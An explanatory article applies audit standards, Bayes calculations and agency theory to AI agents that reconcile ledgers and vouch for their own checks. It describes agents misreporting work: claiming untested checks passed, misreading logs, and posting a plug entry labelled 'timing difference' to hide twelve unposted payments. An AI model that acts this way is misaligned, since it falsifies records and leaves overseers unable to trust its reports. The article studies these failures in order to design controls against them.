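# Reconciliation controls when an AI agent does the data work and reports its own checks

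## Reconciliation, segregation of duties and the agent that signs off its own work

Internal controls are the steps an organisation builds into its processes to prevent or detect errors and fraud. Two of the oldest in finance are reconciliation and segregation of duties. In reconciliation, someone compares two records of the same facts and explains every difference. Under segregation of duties, one person does the work and another checks it. Companies and governments use both mostly for ledgers, bank accounts and stock, but both suit any data that moves from one system to another.

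Finance departments are now handing parts of this work to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as code, files and databases. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) describes one that pulls balances from the ledgers, runs the reconciliations, follows up exceptions and compiles a package for a person to review. The paper was written for COSO, a joint committee of five accounting and auditing bodies whose control framework many companies follow. The reviewer receives the agent's own account of the work, including its attestation, a statement that a check took place and what it found, on which other people will rely. The question is which of the old controls are still effective when one system both does the work and vouches for it, and which become formalities.

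### What a reconciliation compares

The standard example is a bank reconciliation. At the end of each month, an accountant matches the payments in the company's ledger against those on the bank's statement. Most match, and the rest need an explanation. A cheque that the supplier has not yet paid in is a timing difference. It needs no new ledger entry, so the accountant lists it and waits for it to clear. A bank charge that nobody entered and a payment that somebody entered twice are mistakes in the ledger, and somebody has to correct them.

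The current edition of the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) control rules for federal agencies is *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Under these standards, managers compare transactions in two sets of records, identify which are recorded correctly, incorrectly or not yet at all, and explain the differences.

Explaining the differences between two records takes time. Comparing their totals is much faster, but agreeing totals are weaker evidence than matched items because errors can offset each other.

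| Supplier number | Amount in bank file | Amount in ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 4017 | $100 | $100 |
| 4022 | $200 | $300 |
| 4031 | $300 | $200 |
| Sum: 12,070 | $600 | $600 |

Each record holds three payments totaling $600, yet two of the three suppliers have the wrong balance. According to GAO, a control that works on smaller units is generally more precise than one that works on a grand total.

### Control totals

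Control totals remain useful because they take little work to compute. A control total is a count or sum that someone takes before processing and compares with the same figure afterwards. The simplest is a record count. If 10,000 rows went in, 10,000 should come out. A money total works the same way. A hash total is a sum of numbers that nobody would otherwise add, such as supplier or account numbers, and has nothing to do with encryption. In the table above, the hash total is 12,070. If a clerk had posted a payment to supplier 4023 instead of 4022, the count and the money total would still agree, but the hash total would be 12,071.

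IBM's manual for the 1130, a 1960s computer that read punched cards, describes item counts, control totals and "hash" totals. Payment files still carry all three. In Personify's *Company/Batch Control Record Format*, a specification for direct debits on the US interbank network, each batch ends with a count of entries, a hash total (the sum of the receiving banks' identification numbers) and the total dollars. The *batch control* entry on Encyclopedia.com describes a related control, numbering the records consecutively so that a missing one leaves a gap.

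None of these figures replaces item-by-item matching. The Association of Corporate Treasurers says in ACT Wiki's *Hash total* that hash totals can find omissions and duplicates, but not every error. For example, the table shows that swapping two suppliers' amounts leaves the count, the money total and the hash total unchanged.

The usefulness of a control total also depends on where the first figure comes from. ACT Wiki describes a hash total that is sent with the original data so that the recipient can recalculate it and compare. If the party that processes the data also produces the first figure, perhaps after tidying the file, it is comparing two of its own figures.

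### Two directions of testing

Item-by-item matching can start from the ledger or from the documents, and each direction tests something different. An auditor who picks a ledger entry and looks for the invoice or bank record behind it is testing whether the entry is real. Picking an invoice and looking for it in the ledger tests whether anything is missing. GAO calls these two aims validity and completeness. Validity means that every recorded transaction occurred, belongs to the organisation and followed the prescribed procedures, while completeness means that every transaction that occurred is in the records. AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* recommends working from documents to ledger to test completeness.

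Neither direction of testing can replace the other. A sample of ledger entries, however large, cannot include a payment missing from the ledger, and a sample of invoices cannot reveal a ledger entry made without an invoice.

### The four duties

All of this assumes that the person doing the comparison is careful and honest, and organisations divide duties because they cannot count on that. GAO separates four responsibilities: authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the related assets. Someone who holds two of them may be able to commit fraud. A clerk who opens the post and also keeps the customer accounts can pocket a cheque and write off the customer's balance, so the books still agree with the cash in the bank. A manager who approves new suppliers and also releases payments can pay a company that does not exist. If either of them also does the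 reconciliation, it is unlikely to expose the fraud, because the person checking is the one who committed it.

GAO names error, alongside misuse and fraud, as a reason to segregate duties. People who check their own work tend to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. A bookkeeper who mistakenly thinks that refunds appear in the file as positive numbers when posting them will still think so when checking the entries an hour later.

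Two employees can collude to get around segregation of duties, and a small office may not have four people to divide the work among. Where full separation is impractical, GAO tells managers to design an alternative, which auditors usually call a compensating control. For example, the owner of a small firm might open the bank statements herself.

With an agent, the separation between recording and reviewing can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. A company lets the agent read the bank file, post to the ledger and run the reconciliation because the task needs all three permissions, and the agent then reviews its own entries. Emett and colleagues give a realistic example of this set-up, in which a reconciliation agent posts entries automatically once its confidence in a match passes a tested threshold and sends everything else to a human queue. They advise separating the people who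 can change an AI system's settings from those who approve its output, and treating that output as a claim that needs validation. Under auditors' detailed rules on what counts as validation, a statement from the party under review is weak evidence.

### How an agent produces its report

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding program that lets the model act. The model writes a request, such as code that loads a file into a database. The harness runs the code and adds any printed output to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and this loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a closing message instead. The trace is the recorded sequence of those actions and their outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing such systems, also calls it a "transcript" or "trajectory".

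The closing message is the work report, the agent's account of what it did and the results of its checks. An agent may also write one partway through a long job. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) break each report into checkable claims. "All checks passed" and "10,000 records processed" are both claims. The model generates these sentences like all its text, from its instructions and whatever part of the trace is in its input, and nothing in the basic loop compares them with the trace or the database. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the booking database.

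Yang and colleagues note that software developers rarely follow an agent's individual actions, and that an agent resuming a job in a new session depends on the records of earlier sessions, so a false claim can become the starting point for later work. A manager who supervises a reconciliation without redoing it is in much the same position as those developers. In the usual arrangement for inventory, as GAO describes it, staff investigate and resolve discrepancies, and management inspects the documentation to check that they did so properly. When an agent does the reconciliation, it also writes the documentation that management inspects.

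### Four routes to a false pass

A false pass is a report that a check passed when the work is wrong or nobody did the check properly. It can happen in four ways.

Agents sometimes report a check that they never ran on the finished work. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, six reports on newly built agents contained claims that the trace contradicted. In four of the six, the agent vouched for code, or part of it, that had never run in its final form. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A bookkeeping agent would do the same if it reconciled at noon, corrected a date format at one o'clock, reloaded the file and reported the noon result.

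A check can also run on the wrong data. Yang and colleagues found an agent that had submitted a fix for a live service and then reported the service "deployed and healthy". The agent had run the health check, but the result showed an older version of the code because the new version had not yet started. In ledger work, this could easily happen when an agent cleans the data. Suppose it drops forty rows that have no supplier number, loads the cleaned file into the ledger, and then reconciles the ledger against that same file. The two agree to the cent because both are missing the forty rows. The gap shows up only when the ledger is compared with the source record, the original data as it arrived from outside.

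An agent can also misread the result of a check. In another case collected by Yang and colleagues, an agent ran Biome, a tool that inspects program code for errors, and filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". It saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and announced "All clean." That line shows that Biome looked at 236 files, but it can appear alongside error messages, and a later run did find a formatting error. An agent could similarly take a loading program's message "10,000 records read" to mean that the records had been posted. Agents can also miscount. One added four task files to an existing six and reported fourteen, although the files themselves were in order.

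Finally, someone can change the data so that the check passes. The classic way is to add what accountants call a plug entry, an unsupported entry whose only purpose is to make two totals agree. Deleting the rows that do not match also works. Such changes are hard to spot from the check alone, because the check ran on the current ledger and the agent read the result correctly. The ledger totals do agree, but reporting "difference zero" gives a misleading picture of the payments.

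None of the four requires an intention to deceive. An agent with permission to post entries and an instruction to continue until the difference is zero can satisfy the instruction by posting a plug. Tired people do this too at quarter-end. Yang and colleagues point out that false claims need not involve fabricated work, and in their cases such claims appear next to genuine edits and passing tests. This affects the choice of controls, because much fraud prevention relies on fear of discovery, which does not address mistakes made without a motive, such as misreading a log.

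### Twelve missing payments

Suppose a company receives from its bank a file of 10,000 supplier payments totaling $1,250,000 and has an agent load them into the ledger. Twelve payments, totaling $4,310, fail to load, perhaps because their supplier numbers are out of date. The loading program skips them and writes each one to an error log. The agent compares the totals and finds the ledger $4,310 short. It posts a single entry for $4,310 with the description "timing difference" and compares the totals again. Then it reports 10,000 records processed, zero difference and all checks passed.

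| | Bank file | Ledger after loading | Ledger after the extra entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 10,000 | 9,988 | 9,988 |
| Other entries | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | $1,250,000 | $1,245,690 | $1,250,000 |
| Difference from the file | | $4,310 | $0 |

The totals agree because the agent calculated the extra entry as the difference between them. If *S* is the total of the bank file and *L* the total of the ledger, the entry is *S* − *L*, and the new ledger total is *L* + (*S* − *L*) = *S*, so the second comparison could not have failed. If four hundred payments had gone missing instead of twelve, the entry would have been larger and the difference would still have been zero.

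The agent did read 10,000 rows, but it counted them in the file. The ledger has only 9,989 new lines, one of which is not a payment. So the count comes from the wrong data and the zero from altered data, and either error can produce a false pass. "All checks passed" may even be accurate for the checks the agent ran, since the report doesn't list them.

The label "timing difference" is also wrong. A real timing difference disappears when the slower record catches up, but these twelve payments will not appear in the ledger until somebody enters them. The bank has already paid the suppliers, but the ledger still shows the money as owing, so the company may well pay some of them twice. The sum is about a third of one percent of the total, which makes it easy to approve without investigation. All twelve payments are listed in the loading program's error log, which the agent's report does not mention.

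## How much a reported pass is worth: the theory

A manager who reads "all checks passed" on the supplier payments knows only that the agent wrote those words. How much the report should raise her confidence depends on how often the agent would write the same thing about a job that had gone wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate the increase.

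In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 loading jobs, 800 are correct. The check catches 90% of the bad jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, so it passes 760 correct jobs and 20 wrong ones, and fails the other 220. These rates are illustrative, and real ones have to come from experiments.

| What the agent reports | Correct jobs reported as passed | Wrong jobs reported as passed | Chance that a reported pass is correct |
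|---|---|---|---|
| Every result faithfully | 760 | 20 | 97.4% |
| Half of all failures as passes | 780 | 110 | 87.6% |
| "Passed" every time | 800 | 200 | 80% |

If the agent reports its checks faithfully, a pass can raise the manager's confidence from 80% to about 97%. If it reports half of the 220 failures as passes, she receives 110 extra passes, 90 of them on wrong jobs, and a pass should raise her confidence only to about 88%. If the agent always writes "passed", a pass should leave her confidence at 80%.

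The same sum is shorter in odds. Before the report, the odds that a job is correct are 4 to 1. A reported pass multiplies them by the chance of that report on a correct job, divided by its chance on a wrong one. With faithful reporting the multiplier is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, and the odds become 38 to 1. Statisticians call such a multiplier a Bayes factor, and Derks, de Swart and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*, use it to quantify statistical evidence in auditing. If *u* is the share of failures that the agent reports as passes, the multiplier is

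(0.95 + 0.05*u*) / (0.10 + 0.90*u*)

The likelihood ratio of a reported pass falls quickly at first as misreporting increases. Misreporting only one failure in ten as a pass cuts it from 9.5 to about 5. Improving the check does little to offset the misreporting. If half of the failures are still reported as passes, even a perfect check raises confidence only from 87.6% to 88.9%.

The arithmetic is the same whatever the reason a report is wrong. Suppose the agent skips the check on a random half of the jobs, writes "passed" for those, and reports the other results accurately. The manager again receives 780 correct passes and 110 wrong ones. A plug entry guarantees a pass, so the multiplier is 1 and the reported pass gives no evidence that the work is correct.

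A reported failure is equally likely to be real whether the agent reports all the failures or only half of them. Of the 220 failures in the faithful case, 180 are real, or 82%; when the agent reports only half, 90 of 110 are real, also 82%. So a manager who follows up the reported failures and finds that most are real has learned nothing about the passes.

### The audit risk model

Auditors approach the problem from the other end. They fix the risk they will accept and work out how much checking it requires. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the US regulator that oversees the auditors of listed companies, defines the terms. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts containing a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to such an error before anyone considers the controls. Control risk is the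 risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the error in time, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures miss it. The usual model multiplies them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

With a target audit risk of 5%, an inherent risk of 100% and a control risk of 20%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 0.05 / (1 × 0.20) = 25%. If control risk is 100%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of only 5%. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor needs evidence from testing the controls to set control risk below the maximum. An agent's untested statement that its checks passed would therefore leave control risk at 100%.

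The difference in work is large. Suppose an auditor tests for the twelve unposted payments among 10,000 by drawing payments at random from the bank file and looking for each one in the ledger. Drawing about 1,100 leaves a 25% chance of missing all twelve, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 2,200.

*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, gives a version of the product form that splits detection risk in two, and describes it as an aid to planning rather than a complete formula. Johnstone's *Audit risk in terms of probabilities* (1994) objects more sharply to an Australian version. The product gives the probability that an error occurs and gets past both the controls and the auditor, but someone holding accounts that the auditor has already accepted needs the probability of an error given that acceptance.

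In the faithful case above, the two figures are close, because 20 wrong passes are 2% of the 1,000 jobs and 2.6% of the 780 passes. The gap grows when more of the work is wrong. If only 200 of the 1,000 jobs were correct, the same check would pass 190 correct jobs and 80 wrong ones. The product would be 8%, but 30% of the 270 passes would be wrong. The reader needs the second figure. Calculating it requires the rate of false alarms as well as the rate of misses, as Johnstone points out, and the audit risk model does not include false alarms.

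The factors also tend to move together. Messier found that auditors who rated inherent risk higher tended to rate control risk higher too (summarised in the *Journal of Accountancy*, 2000). The same is likely with an agent, because inconsistent dates and missing supplier numbers in a bank file make both errors and a faulty check more likely. The factors can still be multiplied if each is conditional on the ones before it. Control risk is then the chance that the check misses the errors this agent makes on this kind of data, which a miss rate from clean test files does not measure.

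### Cushing's reliability model

Both calculations stop when the check gives its result. Barry Cushing's 1974 model of internal control goes on to what happens next. It followed a working paper, Cushing's *A mathematical approach to the analysis and design of internal control systems* (1973), and applies reliability theory, which engineers use to work out how likely a system is to function from the reliability of its parts. Vasarhelyi (1980), in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research*, restates the formula. If *R* is the probability that a record is free of a given kind of error before a control, the probability afterwards is

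*R*·*s* + *R*·(1 − *s*)·*d* + (1 − *R*)·*e*·*c*

Here *s* is the chance that the control gives no signal when there is no error, and *e* is the chance that it signals an error that exists. After a signal, *c* is the chance that somebody corrects a real error, and *d* is the chance that somebody recognises a false alarm and leaves the record alone.

With the rates used so far (*R* = 0.80, *s* = 0.95, *e* = 0.90), the result depends heavily on the response:

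| What the agent does when the check signals an error | Records correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| Repairs every real error and ignores false alarms | 98% |
| Repairs half of the real errors and ignores false alarms | 89% |
| Posts a plug for every real error and ignores false alarms | 80% |
| Posts a plug for every signal, false alarms included | 76% |

In the last row, the control makes the ledger worse than it would be with no check. This can happen in an ordinary bank reconciliation if the agent posts an entry for an uncleared cheque just to bring the difference to zero.

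A record can contain several kinds of error, and Cushing multiplies the reliability for each kind to get the overall reliability. If there are ten kinds and the reliability for each is 98%, the overall reliability is 82%. Vasarhelyi adds that a control aimed closely at one kind of error is likely to do little about the others. Batch totals, for example, may catch wrong amounts but are useless against collusion.

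Cushing's formula also works for a chain of controls, where the output of one is the input of the next. A second control with the same rates, and a correct response to every signal, would raise 98% to 99.8%, assuming it catches 90% of the errors the first one missed. But according to Vasarhelyi, Bodnar pointed out in 1975 that controls may not be independent, which would make simple multiplication doubtful.

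### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 90% of the errors the first misses, so together they miss 10% × 10% = 1% of errors.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses have a shared cause. Both checkers may have instructions that describe refunds as positive numbers, or both may be reading the cleaned file, which is missing forty rows. Out of 1,000 errors, both miss the same 50 because of the shared cause. Each also misses 50 of the remaining 950 for separate reasons, and about three of those overlap by chance. Both checkers therefore miss about 53 of the same errors, or just over 5%.

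| Number of checkers | Errors all of them miss, independent | Errors all of them miss, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

The right-hand column never falls below 5%, however many checkers the company adds. Making each checker more careful about its individual slips also has almost no effect, because those slips account for only about three of the 53 errors that get through. Getting below 5% requires removing the shared cause, for example by giving one checker the source record instead of the cleaned file.

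The one-half figure is an assumption, and the overlap between two actual models needs to be measured. But the calculation shows why a checker's own miss rate is a poor guide to its value as a second check. In this example, the second checker catches 90% of errors when it works alone but only 47% of the errors that the first checker missed. The 47% is the figure to use in Cushing's chain or the audit risk model.

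### What agency theory adds

Checkers can make the same mistakes without colluding. Agency theory, the branch of economics that studies delegating work to people who know more about it than whoever is paying, covers the case where they do collude. Economists call the person doing the job the "agent", but this section uses "worker" to avoid confusion with AI agents.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper, published as a journal article in 1986) models an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor examines a sample and reports the number of faulty parts to the owner, who can otherwise observe only that the parts have arrived. If the worker and supervisor can't make hidden payments to each other, the owner can get honest reports by paying the supervisor a flat salary, which leaves no reason to lie. The owner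 then cuts the worker's pay when the report is bad.

Hidden payments undo this. The worker can share the proceeds of a good report with the supervisor, so both gain from understating the faults, and the owner learns nothing. The supervisor is then "completely useless", and the owner would do better not to hire one. Tirole treats this as an extreme case. If the owner later sees a result related to quality, such as customer returns, the owner can tie the supervisor's pay to it, and supervision regains some value.

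The supervisor's reward is seldom money. Tirole's examples include workers who keep the peace on the shop floor for a foreman who covers for them, and defence contractors who hire the officials they used to deal with. Such exchanges are easier to sustain over a long relationship, so organisations rotate supervisors and bring in consultants and outside auditors who will soon leave.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best contract may be to send in the external auditor at random. Heavier penalties have a drawback, because a manager with more to lose will offer the internal auditor a bigger bribe. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes agreeing to misreport what the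 supervisor found from agreeing that the supervisor will not look. The first corresponds to a failure reported as a pass and the second to a check that nobody ran. Both had the same effect in the Bayes calculation.

A second signature can keep some value even when nobody can verify what the signatories report. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (Baliga, 1999) shows this with a payment scheme. Suppose a job costs the worker either $60 or $100 in effort. The owner cannot tell which, so must pay $100. A supervisor sometimes discovers that the cost is $60. The owner asks the worker and supervisor separately and pays neither if their answers differ. If both say $60, the worker gets $60 and the supervisor gets $32. If neither reports a low cost, the worker gets $100 and the supervisor gets nothing.

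Suppose also that a bribe loses 20% of its value on the way, perhaps because the worker and supervisor have to disguise it. The worker would gain $40 by hiding the low cost, but would have to spend all of it to replace the $32 the supervisor would lose. The bribe is therefore not worth offering, and the owner pays $92 instead of $100. If bribes lost no value, the supervisor's share would rise to $40 and the owner would pay $100 again, so having a supervisor would save nothing.

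### Does collusion theory apply to AI agents?

An agent that checks its own work is the extreme case of Baliga's model. The worker and supervisor are one system, so nothing has to pass between them and coordinating their stories takes no effort. Both the theory and common sense imply that the second sign-off has no value.

Tirole's theory is harder to apply to two separate agents. They draw no wages, and a session with no memory of earlier ones has no long relationship in which to return favours. His remedy of rotating staff would therefore do little. Replacing a reviewing agent with another copy of the same model brings in the same habits, and two copies can approve the same mistake without communicating. For most pairs of agents, the shared-cause calculation describes the danger better than bribery does.

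AI agents get their incentives from training, commonly reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score rises when the final report says "passed", and nobody compares the report with the data, training makes that sentence more likely whether or not it is true. If developers train a worker and a reviewer together and reward both when the reviewer accepts the job, both score higher when the reviewer accepts bad work than when it rejects it. This has the structure of Tirole's problem, with the shared reward in place of the bribe, and it doesn't require intent from either model.

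Tirole's solution for the supervisor, a flat salary, does not work for training an AI reviewer. It removes a human supervisor's reason to lie, and the supervisor still knows how to count faulty parts. A model that received the same score for every verdict would learn nothing from it. The developer has to score the reviewer's verdicts against independently known answers, for example by planting errors in the files. Rewarding two models just for agreeing, a crude copy of Baliga's scheme, could teach both to report "passed" every time.

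Unlike the agent, the people around it have wages and deadlines. A finance manager who is judged on closing the books by the fifth of the month gains from a clean report, and may instruct the agent to continue until the difference is zero. The economic theory then applies with little change, because the manager responsible for checking the agent benefits from its false pass. Random outside audits remain useful because they can deter the manager, even though they cannot deter the agent, and because they show how often reported passes are wrong.

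### Reported status and verified status

A company may put several approvals between an agent's report and the final decision without anyone looking at the data. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe this problem in software development. A program that coordinates coding agents may accept a job because the agent's output contains the text "tests: pass". The agent may have run the tests or only claimed to. They argue that treating the text as verified adds "no new epistemic access", meaning that nobody learns anything about the code beyond what the agent claimed.

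Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If the program approves every job the agent reports as passed, then once the report is known, approval is equally likely whether the job is correct or wrong, so it multiplies the odds that the job is correct by 1. A report that deserved 88% confidence still deserves 88% after ten such approvals, though it may look much better supported. When something goes wrong, the human reviewer points to the automated checks, which are based on the agent's statement that it had finished.

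Romanchuk and Bondar's companion paper, *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), extends the argument to a second model called in as an expert or validator. It divides tools into observers (such as a database query), computations (such as sorting the results), and generators (such as another language model). Only observers and computations can supply observations. A generator's opinion remains weak support however capable the model is, but many agent frameworks mix it in with other tool results.

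This rule is useful for reading a trace, but it discounts second models too heavily. Even a fallible model shifts the odds if it opens the bank file and flags wrong jobs more often than correct ones. It adds nothing only when its verdict depends on the report alone, and even then it may spot a contradiction that a tired manager overlooked. The rule is also too lenient about database queries, which count as observations even when the agent has just posted a plug. People can still misread the zero a query returns when the tool is labelled correctly.

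*The Responsibility Vacuum* also argues that when agents produce decisions faster than a person can examine them, the person keeps approving them but relies on green ticks, and the records look the same as when somebody read the work. It claims that adding automated checks makes this worse, because ticks are quicker to read than the underlying files. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements. It is more convincing about responsibility than about accuracy, because a program that recomputes the balance from the source record and blocks the job if the result doesn't match catches errors even if nobody reads its output.

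Romanchuk and Bondar see three options: slow the agents down, make somebody answerable for whole batches instead of single decisions, or accept that the system decides and hold the organisation liable. The second suits finance, where auditors already judge large populations from samples. In an example in the PCAOB sampling standard, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the true deviation rate is unlikely to exceed 5%. A manager with 4,000 reported passes a month could have someone redo 60 of them, chosen at random, from the source records. If 5% of the passes were false, a sample of 60 would contain no false passes less than one time in twenty. The sample would directly estimate how far she can trust a reported pass, without her needing to know how good the agent's check is or how faithfully the agent reports it.

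## What auditing standards and control guidance accept as evidence

A manager who has 60 jobs redone from the source records is doing a small version of what auditors do routinely. Auditors have detailed rules about what they accept as evidence of someone else's work, and most of those rules have an equivalent for an agent's work report.

In the US, auditors of listed companies must follow PCAOB standards once the Securities and Exchange Commission approves them, as it did in December 2023 for the current standard on confirmations. The standards don't bind a company's finance department or the developer of an agent, but they affect the company indirectly, because an auditor who can't get acceptable evidence has to do more work or withhold a clean opinion.

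None of the PCAOB standards discussed here is specific to AI. According to CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, the board's recent technology amendments deal with computer analysis in general, and audit firms assume the older standards permit AI as long as the firms validate it. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports that auditors have asked the board for more guidance.

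The texts written with agents in mind are advice. They include COSO's February 2026 guidance (the paper by Emett and colleagues), a paper from the accounting firm KPMG, and guidance from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC announced its guidance as the first from any audit regulator. The law firm RPC calls the FRC's guidance "non-prescriptive" in *The risks and rewards of AI*.

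All these texts, binding or not, record professional judgement. The PCAOB ranks some tests above others without giving error rates, and COSO presents its validation methods as emerging practice. The texts are good evidence of what an auditor would accept, but much weaker evidence of how many false passes a control would catch.

### Ranking evidence by its source

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it consists of original documents rather than copies or converted files. Copies and converted files are only as reliable as the controls over the conversion.

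For the 10,000 supplier payments, a file that the reviewer downloads from the bank ranks highest, followed by the copy that the agent saved, the agent's cleaned version, and finally the sentence "10,000 records processed". The loading program's error log also ranks above that sentence if the agent can't edit the log.

Reliable evidence can still be irrelevant. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider when a test took place, how detailed it was, and whether its design would reveal overstatement or understatement. If an agent reconciles a file and reloads it an hour later, the reconciliation took place too early to be evidence about the reloaded data. A comparison of grand totals is not detailed enough.

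The PCAOB also warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Ten approvals that all depend on one work report therefore remain weak evidence, as they did under Bayes' rule. When two sources conflict, the auditor must do the work needed to resolve the conflict. In the payments example, the error log lists twelve failures and the agent's report lists none, so a reviewer who followed this rule could not accept the report until someone explained the difference. She would need the log to see the conflict, and the agent's report doesn't mention the log.

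### Asking, watching, reading and redoing

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) covers audits of a company's internal controls. It ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from inquiry (asking people), which produces the least, to re-performance, which produces the most. The table adds counterparts for an agent and applies them to the twelve missing payments.

| Test, weakest first | With a human bookkeeper | With an agent | Would it find the missing payments? |
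|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask whether she did the reconciliation | Read the work report or ask a follow-up question | No, if the answer repeats the report |
| Observation | Watch her do one | Watch a live run | Only if somebody watches that run closely |
| Inspection | Read the reconciliation and its supporting documents | Read the trace and the loading program's log | Yes, if the reviewer opens the log or questions the $4,310 entry |
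| Re-performance | Do the reconciliation again | Match the bank file to the ledger with a separate program | Yes |

An auditor can never conclude from inquiry alone that a control works. The person who performed the control may have misunderstood it or forgotten a step, or may have something to hide, and their answer repeats the claim that the auditor is supposed to test. Asking an agent "Are you sure?" has the same weakness. The agent's answer may be even weaker evidence than a bookkeeper's, because an agent in a new session without the earlier trace has no record of the work.

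The ranking is harder to apply to inspection when an agent does the reconciliation. Paperwork for a human reconciliation usually comes from several parties. The bank issues the statement, a clerk marks the matches, and a supervisor initials the page. An agent can generate the checklist, the explanations and the conclusion in one pass, so a reviewer who inspects them is still relying on the agent's own account, as in an inquiry. The trace is better evidence because the harness records the agent's commands and their outputs as they happen.

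The PCAOB states that observation shows only what happened at the time, and that people may work differently when somebody is watching. Similarly, a successful demonstration of an agent on one month's file doesn't show what it will do with a differently formatted file or after a model update.

Auditors also distinguish recalculation, which only checks arithmetic, from re-performance, which means carrying out the whole procedure independently. In the payments example, recalculation would confirm the false pass, because $1,245,690 plus $4,310 equals $1,250,000. Re-performance that starts from the source record is what this reference calls independent recomputation. The PCAOB allows auditors to test every item where they can automate the test effectively. A program can match all 10,000 payments, so there is no need to draw the sample of 1,100 or 2,200 that the earlier calculation required.

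The PCAOB's *AS 2201* requires auditors to judge the severity of a deficiency by the misstatement it could reasonably let through, whether or not one has occurred. The size of this error would therefore not determine how serious the weakness is, because an agent that can post a $4,310 plug may be able to post one for $400,000.

The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than a control that depends on an individual, if the IT controls around it are effective. That makes sense for a fixed matching program but fits an agent less well, because an agent may write different code each month and a model update can change how it works. The PCAOB also lists changes in key personnel among the risks to consider, and a new model version is the closest equivalent for an agent.

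### Testing the list and the file

Auditors often start from a report the client produced, such as a list of unpaid invoices. Testing the listed invoices cannot reveal a missing one, so the PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of such information, or the controls over them. They must also consider whether the information is detailed enough.

The counterpart for an agent is the exception list it gives to its reviewer. Suppose the agent reports 9,985 matched payments and three exceptions, and the manager carefully investigates all three. The agent has accounted for 9,988 of the 10,000 payments in the bank file, and she can discover that twelve are missing only by starting from the bank's count.

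A newer paragraph of *AS 1105* is an even closer fit. It covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then passed to its auditor. It applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to the PCAOB. The auditor must understand where the information came from, how the company processed it and what the company changed. The auditor must then either test for modifications and evaluate their effect, or test the controls over receiving and processing the information.

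An agent that drops forty rows from a bank file has modified external information in this sense. The rule allows changes, and cleaning a file is often necessary. A practical control is to keep the original file where the agent cannot write, compare the cleaned version with it row by row, and require a reason for each dropped row.

Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* reports that the PCAOB has consistently found deficiencies at a significant rate, both in how auditors test clients' information and in how they handle outside evidence. If trained auditors facing inspection often skip this step or do it badly, a finance manager in the last days of a quarter probably will too, which is a good reason to automate the comparison.

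### What a signature adds

Near the end of an audit, management signs a letter to the auditor. In *AS 2805*, the PCAOB says the signatories normally include the chief executive and the chief financial officer. They confirm, among other things, that they have made all financial records available and that no material transactions are missing from the books.

Management's representation letter is part of the audit evidence, but it is "not a substitute" for testing. Auditors must obtain it even when they have already resolved the matters it covers through testing. If they cannot test a material item, management's assurance about it does not replace the test, and they must qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

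If other evidence contradicts a statement in management's representation letter, the PCAOB requires the auditor to investigate and to reconsider how far to rely on management's other statements. The same approach suits an AI agent's work reports. A manager who discovers that "10,000 records processed" was wrong should also stop relying on "no duplicates found" until somebody has tested it.

Management's representation letter puts earlier oral answers in writing, reduces misunderstandings, and provides evidence of plans that may not appear in any ledger, such as closing a line of business. An agent's attestation can do some of this. If it states which file the agent compared, when, and with what result, a reviewer can test each claim.

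The analogy does not extend to responsibility. An executive who signs a false letter can lose her job and may face prosecution, so she has a reason to ask questions before signing. She can also refuse to sign, which under *AS 2805* rules out a clean opinion and ordinarily leads the auditor to give no opinion or resign, so a refusal is a strong warning. An agent faces no such penalties and will usually produce a closing statement about checks if its instructions call for one, so its willingness to make the statement is weak evidence. The statement's only value is as information, which the Bayes calculation measures.

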